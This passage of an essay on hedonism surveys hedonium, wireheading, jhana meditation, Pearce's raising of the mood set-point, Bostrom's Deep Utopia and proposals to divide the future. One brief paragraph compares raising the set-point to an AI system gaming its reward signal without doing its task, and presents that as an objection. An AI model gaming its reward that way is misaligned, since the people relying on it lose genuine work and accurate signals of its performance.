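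MacAskill's own theory, set out in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), treats near-duplicates much like exact duplicates. A second copy is worth almost as much as the first, but the total value of any one kind of experience approaches a ceiling. The table compares three ways of using enough matter for 1,000 minds. In the last column, a group of similar minds with total pleasure S is worth 10,000 × S / (10,000 + S), an invented formula with the right general shape.

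| The 1,000 minds | Every mind counts | Identical minds count once | Near-duplicates add less and less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, 100 each | 100,000 | 100 | 9,091 |
| Near-copies, 99.9 each | 99,900 | 99,900 | 9,090 |
| Very different minds, 60 each | 60,000 | 60,000 | 59,642 |

Under God's premise, only exact copies count for less, so a builder can avoid the penalty by giving up 0.1 per cent of the pleasure to make the minds differ. The very different minds rank first only in the last column. God never faces this choice because, as MacAskill notes, he gives up nothing by making one more universe.

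The ranking in the last column depends on the view that variety makes a world better even when it benefits nobody in it. Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes some people worse off and no one better off. MacAskill replies that the value lies in the pattern of the whole world. He also asks whether you would spend a very long life repeating your single best moment, even if you could never get bored, and thinks many people would not. *Population ethics and the value of variety* appeals to a similar intuition, that ten equally happy people seem worth more if they are all different than if they are exactly alike. A strict hedonist can dismiss both intuitions, so the only reason for variety that "Answer to Job" offers them is the serial-number one.

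### One experience or two

Nick Bostrom had rejected the premise nine years before the parable, in *Quantity of experience* (2006). He asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one, and argues that they have two. He calls this view Duplication and the opposing view Unification. He does not address how many persons there are, since two people might conceivably share one experience, or one person might have the same experience twice. Alexander's God talks about persons, but hedonists add up experiences, so the argument about hedonium needs Unification.

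In Bostrom's simplest argument, someone is deciding whether to copy a brain that is in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no objection to making it. That seems plainly wrong. Anyone who counts a billion copies of a blissful brain as one also has to count a billion copies of a brain in agony as one.

He then considers an infinite universe, which he thought likely given the evidence at the time. Chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere in it. If Unification were true, nobody in that universe could cause any pleasure or pain, because every possible experience would already exist. In a universe where some states had not yet occurred, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it happened to enter a new state, and stop at 10:34.

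Unification would also undermine science in an infinite universe. Suppose the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin. Some unlucky observers will measure 3.1, but far more will measure 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. If each possible experience counts only once, the two readings are equally common and a reading of 2.7 is no longer evidence.

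Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagined swapping two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. You never seem to move during the swap, yet at the end your brain is on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there were two matching streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.

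Bostrom imagines sliding a sheet of insulation lengthwise through all the wires and components of a computer running a conscious mind, along a plane that no current crosses. The result is two computers running the same program and, on his view, two experiences. If the program is blissful, the insulation has doubled the bliss. The most efficient hedonium might therefore be a computer sliced as thinly as physics allows, though this seems to change how the bliss is counted more than it achieves anything. Even so, the case of the copied agony seems harder to accept than the sliced computer.

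### Why the tails come apart

In September 2018 Alexander offered a more general explanation of why futures like these repel people. His Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* builds on a statistical point from *Why the tails come apart*, which Gregory Lewis posted on LessWrong in 2014 under the name Thrasymachus.

If two traits follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction for one is 0.8 times the other, with both measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the average. For example, someone 4 standard deviations above average in grip strength is expected to be 3.2 above average in arm strength. The standard deviation around that prediction is 0.6, so only about one in eleven such people will reach 4 on both. The person with the strongest grip is therefore very strong, but probably does not have the strongest arm.

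Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. For every 10 people four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 500 at +3. Around eleven of those 500 should also be at +2 or more in conscientiousness, which makes them richer than someone at +4 in intelligence with average conscientiousness. Probably none of the 10 is that conscientious. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though more intelligence always helps.

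Alexander applies this to happiness. He had been reading an article, probably Scientific American's *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World, and Finns Aren't Happy about It*, in which a Finnish researcher compares four measures of happiness. The Nordic countries lead when people rate their lives from 0 to 10. Paraguay, Guatemala and Costa Rica lead on positive emotion, and Togo and Senegal are among the leaders on meaning. Finland does badly on depression in one comparison, though other estimates put it near the average. Alexander also says that Australia does well on depression, a claim that is not in that article.

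He doesn't conclude that happiness is meaningless, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. He imagines a child learning the word from pairs like this one, in which the happier person has more life satisfaction, more positive emotion and more meaning. She can't tell from these examples which of the three "happiness" refers to. Two people can therefore learn different concepts and agree about nearly everything, including that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they might disagree about whether Costa Rica is happier than Finland.

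### Guzey's objection

Alexander assumes that these ingredients occur together in ordinary life. Alexey Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, replies that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated, even perfectly. He argues that the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal, and that each unit of meaning takes away a unit of positive emotion.

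Guzey's evidence is a chief executive's account of crushing stress along with a strong sense of purpose, and some writing by and about soldiers who loved war. He cites no survey or dataset. One of the soldiers says how much *fun* Vietnam was, so his is not a case of meaning at the expense of pleasure. Guzey notices the problem and sketches another diagram with no trade-off in it. He ends up doubting that anyone can survey enough ways of living to find the correlation, which is more defensible than his starting position.

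A perfect negative correlation can be ruled out by finding one person who has more of both than someone else, as with Alexander's millionaire and prisoner. A weaker negative correlation is possible, but the national rankings don't show whether there is one, because different countries could top the two lists even if the correlation were positive. Patterns between countries can also reverse within them. For example, a commenter on Lewis's post noted that less religious countries tend to be healthier, while within rich countries religious people tend to live longer.

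Guzey's choice of examples could also create a trade-off where none exists. Another of Lewis's commenters gave the example of American schools that select students with similar total test scores. Within each school, the students who are better at maths are worse at verbal questions, although in the population people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Similarly, people who stay in a gruelling job presumably get either enjoyment or meaning from it, and those who get neither leave. If Guzey were right about everyone, Alexander would have to explain why people agree so much about ordinary happiness, but the disagreement at the extremes would get worse.

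### Rats on heroin and the transit map

Alexander says he was really writing about morality all along. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that you should give to charity and not rob the poor. But he writes that utilitarianism, taken to the limit, means "we should tile the universe with rats on heroin". At the same limit, religious morality means spending all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone singing praises, and strict rules make everyone a libertarian.

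He then doubts his own metaphor. The person with the strongest grip still has a very strong arm, but a religious believer would see a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not as second best. So he switches to the map of the Bay Area's rail system. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

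He says he doesn't know how to put this mathematically, but a simple curve shows the difference. Let t be the amount of effort a society puts into producing pleasure. The result scores t under one moral system and t − t²/10 under another. At t = 1 the scores are 1 and 0.9, and more effort raises both scores until t reaches 5. At t = 100 the scores are 100 and −900. By contrast, if two traits have a correlation of 0.8, someone far out on one can expect to be four-fifths as far out on the other.

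The conflict also exists within one person. Alexander feels morally that he should follow all the lines at once, which is impossible once they separate, so wherever he ends up, he will feel awful about the lines he left. This explains the revulsion at hedonium quite well. People learned what "good" means from cases where pleasure came with friends, knowledge and achievement, and hedonium has only the pleasure.

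It is a weaker argument *against* hedonium, because it predicts the same revulsion at any single rule taken to its limit, including rules that hedonists dislike. Yudkowsky's complexity of value avoids a single rule, but somebody still has to decide how much of one value to give up for another when they conflict. The map may also explain why Alexander was fine with the lotus gods. They have bliss, perfect knowledge and the serenity of a religious ideal, so they stay close to several of the map's lines, while the wireheads in their dingy room follow only one.

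Alexander says this is a problem only for ethical subjectivists like himself, who think that morality has something to do with our conception of it. Ethical naturalists, who think there are moral facts to discover, can "just do the thing that's actually ethical". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, he still rejects objective morality and admits that he needs to explain how morality can be compelling without it. But naturalists can also face the original problem, because they have to find out what is ethical. If they rely on intuitions about cases, they learned those intuitions from the same ordinary situations as everyone else. That applies to both the hedonist's conviction that more pleasure is always better and other people's horror at the rats.

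A reader called sconn argued that people should stick to things that several moral systems agree are good, and shouldn't put the whole world on drugs even if their own morality required it. Another reader, Simon_Jester, thought this was excellent advice for anyone without the power to remake the world, which is everyone now alive, but saw a problem with it once somebody has that power.

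## Meditative bliss, painless lives and Bostrom's utopia, 2021 onwards

Some meditators say they can enter a state of deep absorption and extreme bliss, which Buddhists call jhana, and then get up and go to work. In October 2021 Alexander approached jhana through a puzzle in neuroscience. Some theories hold that the brain tries to minimise prediction error, the gap between what it expects and what the senses detect. The puzzle is why anyone would then leave a quiet, dark room, where almost nothing surprising happens. The usual answer is that the brain also "predicts" that the body will be well fed, so hunger counts as an error and people go out to eat.

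Another answer, which Alexander attributes to the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson, is that sitting quietly in a dark room is really great (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2021). The Buddha spoke of "rapture and happiness born of seclusion" from sensual pleasures. Alexander previously took the seclusion to mean giving up things like sex, but now thought it might mean shutting out every stimulus, as meditators do when they concentrate hard on the breath.

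Darkness alone does not seem to be enough to produce bliss. A reader on Astral Codex Ten discussed a man named Lakeman, who had spent 24 hours in the dark and come nowhere near it. The reader thought Lakeman might have reached bliss if he had split the same time into 72 daily sessions of 20 minutes and focused on his breath.

### Pleasure without craving

In 2022 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten about Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, who describes his jhanas on Twitter. Asterisk's *Manufacturing Bliss* reports that Cammarata failed to reach them for several years, then succeeded in the summer of 2021 after therapy and other kinds of meditation had quieted his inner voice. According to Alexander, Cammarata finds jhana far better than sex and can enter it whenever he likes, with no side effects, yet he keeps up a normal job and social life and often forgets that jhana is an option.

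Cammarata reports pleasure with hardly any craving, the reverse of the wirehead Alexander described in 2010, who craves the current but gets no joy from it. If Cammarata's account is accurate, a wirehead could feel bliss without craving the device.

Alexander also asked readers to imagine a town with unlimited wonderful food, sex, shows and friends, all free, and to consider how many minutes away it would have to be before they went less than once a week. If a short drive would put them off, they should not be too surprised that a meditator neglects his bliss.

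### Twenty-one yeses and seven noes

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, Alexander counted 21 readers who said they had experienced jhana and seven who were pretty sure it wasn't real as described. One doubter compared the claims to clairvoyance, and another called introspection basically worthless as evidence. Alexander replied that people believe reports of migraines, and of the bliss of the drug MDMA, on the same kind of evidence. Dostoevsky wrote that he would have given ten years of his life for a few seconds of the joy he felt before a seizure, and Alexander saw no reason to believe in blissful seizures but not blissful meditation. He added that intense pleasure, unlike talking to the dead, wouldn't break the known laws of physics.

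That is a good reply to the claim that nothing is happening, but weaker evidence of how much pleasure there is. Benjamin Todd wrote that several teachers had told him he was in the jhanas, and that they felt "kinda nice". Another reader, Tetris McKenna, found the first jhana sublime but agitating once the awe wore off, and came to prefer the calmer ones that follow. We also can't infer from the count how common any of this is, because people who have had an extraordinary experience have more reason to comment than others.

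The claims that jhana is intensely pleasurable and that it isn't addictive are harder to defend together than separately. Outsiders can see from how Cammarata lives that he isn't hooked, but they have to take his word for the pleasure. A sceptic can therefore argue that people rarely bother with jhana because it is only quite nice. One reader cited a 2013 brain-imaging case study that, by his account, found more activity in the dopamine reward system during jhana than at rest. But dopamine tracks wanting better than liking, so this is odd evidence for a pleasure that nobody craves.

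In *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*, Sasha Chapin agrees that the jhanas are pleasurable but thinks the pleasure matters less than people expect. He says he can reliably reach the fifth of the eight classic jhanas. They were the core of his practice for two months, until he tired of them, and he now returns to them once or twice a month. He argues that people want security, affirmation, purpose, food and novelty, and that getting these usually brings pleasure but pleasure can't replace them. He compares pure pleasure to licking sugar cubes instead of eating apple pie. A friend of his who drank some beers alone in a brightly lit room, paying attention to the effects, found alcohol "kind of dumb". Chapin thinks addictive drugs hold people partly because they combine with other things, such as drinking with friends.

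Chapin's experience fits complexity of value well, but a hedonist has two replies. First, losing interest in something shows what people want, which may not be what is good for them, as with the long walks Alexander neglects. Second, Chapin came to find the pleasure monotonous, even annoying, so by then it was no longer pure. His boredom is evidence about brains like his, and the 2014 posthumans who removed their capacity for boredom would not have this problem.

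Other meditators disagree with him. Stephen Zerfas, who has a stake in jhanas because his company Jhourney tries to make them more accessible, thinks people who have moved on from them are missing out. He says he can "splash" a little jhana into a walk in the woods with his partner, which he finds more fulfilling than sitting in jhana all day.

Peter Gerdes, a hedonic utilitarian, suggested it might even be immoral for skilled meditators not to spend much more time in jhana, unless their ordinary lives do a lot of good for others. Alexander said he had no principled position. He compared jhana to an amazing new restaurant that he would gladly visit as part of "a balanced portfolio of activities", but he would not want it to take over his life. Gerdes could ask why balance matters if one activity is better than all the rest. Alexander gave only a practical answer, guessing at the end of the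 post that infinite pleasure "gets kind of old after a while".

### Jo Cameron and the happiness range

Removing pain is a more modest goal than permanent bliss, and Alexander is much warmer towards it. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the Far Out Initiative, a small group that hopes to end suffering through biotechnology, begins with Jo Cameron, a 76-year-old Scottish woman. Researchers at University College London studied her after an anaesthesiologist noticed she needed no pain relief following difficult surgery. She had given birth almost painlessly and had never felt anxious or depressed.

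Alexander considers whether such a person might be defective, for example by being cold or not caring about injustice. The woman taught children with special needs, had a reputation for kindness and patience, and goes to protests. She cries at sad films, has married twice and gets on well with her two children. Philosophers have long said that people need suffering to learn and empathise, and Alexander asks whether "that is just cope".

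One person is enough to refute the claim that *nobody* can live a full life without suffering, but not to show that everyone should live like this. After her first husband's suicide, she was back at work the day after the funeral, saying that when you can't help someone any more you have to help everyone else. That is admirable in its way, but anyone who thinks grief is part of loving a person will feel that something is missing.

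The genetic evidence is weaker. The initiative takes its name from FAAH-OUT, a stretch of DNA in which Cameron has a mutation. An amateur analyst found a few other people with her pattern of mutations in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and none were unusually resistant to pain. Mice without the related FAAH gene do seem to feel less pain, but they still feel some. The group first planned to give people a temporary version of her mutation, but that plan was failing when Alexander interviewed its chief executive, Marcin Kowrygo. The group now hopes to start with gene-edited farm animals that don't suffer. Alexander reports these doubts without giving up on the aim. He grants that there is more to life than not being in pain, but says there is also more to life than having money, and very poor people struggle to enjoy the rest.

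David Pearce, the philosopher behind the idea, wants to go beyond painlessness. In Alexander's illustration, human feelings now run from −50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy), and Pearce would move the whole range to between +50 and +150. A betrayal that feels like −30 today would feel like +70, and a good dinner would go from +10 to +110. The gap is 40 points either way, so people would still prefer dinner to betrayal and could still learn from the difference. A wirehead at a constant +150 has no such gap and no reason to prefer anything. The shift would change comparisons with zero, though, so someone in a miserable marriage would still prefer a happy one but would no longer rather be asleep.

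Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, a revision of a 1999 essay, defends this graded happiness against comparison with the lever-pressing rat. He wants to raise the set-point, the level to which mood tends to return after good and bad events, while leaving thought, motivation and relationships in place. As evidence that this is possible, he cites people who already have a high set-point and function well. He also cites depressed patients with brain implants. When the treatment works, they take more interest in work and other people and don't seek out the electrical stimulation.

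Pearce says true wireheading would raise liking while eliminating wanting, leaving a contented creature with no motive to do anything. Jhana hasn't eliminated wanting in Cammarata, who doesn't crave jhana itself but still wants to do his job and see his friends.

Pearce also answers a newer objection, that raising the set-point resembles an AI system gaming its reward signal without doing its task. He replies that the AI exploits a gap between its reward and what its designers wanted, while evolved creatures have no designer whose purpose they could betray. This reply is incomplete, because people have purposes of their own. Someone who wants to cure a disease can be wrong about having cured it, however happy the belief makes them. Graded happiness is safer than a flat maximum because bad news still feels worse than good news.

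A strict hedonist might still ask why anyone should settle for +70 when +150 is available. In practice, people need the differences to guide what they do, but this reason weakens if machines end up doing everything that needs doing.

### How not to cheat in utopia

Bostrom (2024) starts from that situation in *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that humanity develops superintelligence safely, governs it well and uses its powers wisely, so that human labour becomes obsolete. He calls this "post-instrumentality", because nothing depends on human effort any more. Alexander's review probably appeared on 17 October 2024, the last date on which Scene Wiki's *Nick Bostrom* records Bostrom's name on the blog. The Astral Codex Ten podcast released a reading of the review on 1 November.

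Wireheading comes first, as the fallback if nothing else works. Bostrom asks readers not to scorn it. Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, thinks it disgusts people because the nearest things they know, drugs and porn, are tawdry. A refined version might let you walk through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy you felt at your first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at relativity and St Teresa's ecstasy before God, then have a different blend in the afternoon. If that seems meaningless, engineers could add the *feeling* of meaning. This version is more appealing than static bliss because the feelings vary and nobody is confined to a dingy room.

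Some people may still suspect that it is cheating, and Bostrom offers a series of answers for progressively stricter standards. Someone who objects only to wireheading could spend eternity appreciating art, with a mind upgraded to understand it better than any living critic. Bostrom isn't sure whether interesting art would ever run out, but people could adjust what interests them and notice finer distinctions. They could contemplate finished science in the same way.

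Tea is a more down-to-earth pleasure. Great truths may run out, but Bostrom thinks the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier. Alexander pictures an English aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog and plays some games, which nobody calls wireheading.

People who need drama and the possibility of failure could climb Everest. A nanobot could put them on the summit, but a helicopter can do roughly that today, and climbers don't feel that it spoils the climb. People who insist on making a difference are harder to satisfy. Person A could pledge to be sad unless Person B reaches the top, so that B really does save A from sadness and A gives B a real purpose. Alexander finds this gimmicky and suggests a more natural version, playing in a World Cup that your community cares about.

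The next standard rules out any need that somebody created just to be helpful. The book's best answer is ritual. No robot can fast for you on Yom Kippur, and if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. Beyond that, Alexander doubts that people in utopia can make a unique or interesting contribution to the lives of many living people, but he adds that most people don't make one now. A reader on Astral Codex Ten accepted the comparison but concluded instead that lack of purpose is a problem today as well.

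Another reader proposed engineering minds that find everything they do purposeful. The reply was that Nietzsche despised exactly this in his "last man", who invents happiness by suppressing whatever in himself might object. The exchange shows why the stricter standards exist. A feeling of purpose is easy to supply, but the people who reject it want something to be true of the world, as Yudkowsky did when he refused the pill.

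### What complete knowledge would do to sport and religion

Alexander thinks Bostrom's solutions underestimate how much a deep utopia would know, a worry he had already raised about athletics in 2014. In his example, weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands the biology and training that success depends on. If a computer could use people's genes and training plans to predict exactly how much they would lift in two years, the few with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect plan most closely. Someone who missed a session for their mother's funeral would lose the gold medal to someone who hadn't missed any.

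Random gusts of wind might leave some doubt about the result of a football or baseball game. But if players can redesign their bodies, "talent" becomes a matter of arguing over which modifications the rules allow.

This seems right about watching sport, but less so about taking part. Most people who run a marathon know they won't win, and many can predict their finishing time to within a few minutes. Even with a forecast that you will lift 200 kilos if you train for two years, you still have to do the training.

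Religion may depend more on uncertainty than on effort. A posthuman with an IQ of a billion might work out which religion is true. If none is, the rituals lose their point, and if one is, Alexander thinks going to church would be like doing your taxes. People with no unmet needs would also have little to pray for, and could edit out their sinfulness instead of repenting. A Latter-day Saint among his readers denied that intelligence alone could settle which religion is true, because that church teaches that God has to reveal the highest truths. Plenty of believers already feel certain and don't find worship tedious, so it is not obvious that faith depends on doubt.

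### Utopia-free zones

The only sentences in the book that Alexander liked without reservation were a few passing references to places where utopia is suspended. If climbing Everest doesn't count without a real risk of death, people could climb it in a zone without nanobots, where those who fell would die. Alexander asks what should happen if a dying climber shouts that they regret it and want to be rescued. There might be a safe word, and harsher zones without one. Deciding whether to allow the harsher zones would give utopia some politics, which he considers another plausible source of meaning.

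Alexander then extends the idea to zones that could erase your knowledge of genetics, or of whether God exists, and lower your IQ to 100 so that you couldn't work it out again. Utopia could have its own Amish, who would go hungry if their corn failed. Or you could enter an experience machine, forget your past and spend a century as Napoleon, perhaps with the dull stretches of his life removed. Alexander thinks there must be a good balance between pleasure and struggle, which will differ from person to person, so he imagines "an archipelago of different utopia levels". Moving between levels might be better than staying on one, with bliss as a rest after a gruelling spell in 18th-century France.

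In 2014 Alexander presented forgetfulness and permanent bliss as ways for different beings to escape boredom. In his version ten years later, one person can alternate between them. This is the balanced portfolio from the jhana post on a much larger scale, and it gives the hardship an end and the bliss a contrast. He also returns, more playfully, to his suggestion that all this may already have happened, asking what readers are trying to tell themselves by reading his review.

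The forgetful lives raise two problems. First, a climber can agree on a safe word, but someone who believes he is Napoleon doesn't know there is anything to escape from, so he can only have consented beforehand, as a person he no longer remembers being. Second, Alexander observes that Napoleon's France was full of starving peasants and smallpox victims, but doesn't say who would play them. If they are conscious, one person's adventure makes millions of others suffer. If they aren't, Napoleon spends a century among the kind of mindless simulations that Yudkowsky refused. The forgetters of 2014 avoided this problem by living among others who had made the same choice, but few people would volunteer for a life with smallpox.

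Alexander's biggest complaint is that Bostrom filled the book with odd stories about a fox and a space heater but set none of them in utopia. He isn't sure he could write a utopian story himself and have outsiders recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful. Readers suggested the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, where superintelligent Minds look after everyone and some people surf on lava with no backup copy of themselves. Others replied that Banks cheats by following the few people who get dangerous missions. One proposed P. G. Wodehouse, whose idle Bertie Wooster has a nearly omnipotent valet. Another remarked that the dramas of his own comfortable life were so small that it "would make a lousy book". That counts against using fiction as a test, because a good life can be dull to read about.

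### Later stories, and dividing the future

Alexander returned to post-scarcity and forgetting in 2026. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January, he mocks people in Silicon Valley who fear that they must get rich before superintelligence arrives or stay poor for ever. Even if a few oligarchs capture everything, he writes, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in somebody else's galaxy. But the chance to make a mark may run out, so he advises people to use the remaining years to do something that far-future historians will remember, as Christians remember St Veronica for handing Jesus a cloth. Bostrom could meet this standard only with gimmicks, and Alexander suggests meeting it before utopia begins.

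Astral Codex Ten's *Being John Rawls*, a story from the spring, has a much darker version of the Napoleon holiday. A charity gives people a drug that makes them live another whole life, to find out whether they would be generous if they were rich. A god asleep on a cosmic lotus is dreaming all of this, and dreams that he is a billion billion separate beings. A selfish drunk demands that the god judge him only on what he does while he knows the rules, and wakes as a chicken in a factory farm. Here too a lotus god forgets himself to live as someone else, but he does it to learn morality rather than to relieve boredom. In a note to the Bostrom review, Alexander had imagined waking in Heaven to find that you had been a slaveowner in a simulation and never questioned it.

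The archipelago lets individuals choose how to live. Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available, have recently suggested dividing the universe. Those who want the most intense wellbeing that matter can support would optimise their own share for it, everyone else would do as they liked with theirs, and common rules would forbid extreme suffering. The proposal's supporters fear that the alternative is a compromise too strange for ordinary people and too inefficient for the optimisers.

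Suppose each side values a universe built entirely to its own taste at 100 and one built to the other's at 0. Splitting the universe in half gives both sides 50, which beats a blend that each values at 20. But if one side regards hedonium as an abomination and values a universe full of it at −100, the split gives that side 50 − 50 = 0, and it would prefer the blend. The split therefore depends on people not minding what happens in the other half, and the religious believer in Alexander's 2018 essay minds very much. It also loses what makes the archipelago attractive, the ability to leave, because hedonium need not contain anybody who could decide to move.

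MacAskill would postpone the division. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he gives that name to a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He distrusts utopias because past generations were confident in visions that appalled their descendants. He also objects to solving urgent problems one at a time, because that approach gives no guidance on which to put first when many arrive together. He recommends keeping a wide variety of futures possible and aiming for things that are useful whichever future society chooses, such as abundance, low risk of catastrophe and better ways of arguing about values.

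By that standard, experiencing a jhana or living as Napoleon for a century is a fairly safe experiment, provided that people come back and can report on it. Converting half the galaxies to hedonium is not, and neither is removing the capacity for boredom if nobody afterwards would want it back. But Viatopia doesn't specify when the reflection should stop, and each year of it leaves the optimisers' share of the universe with less bliss than it could hold.
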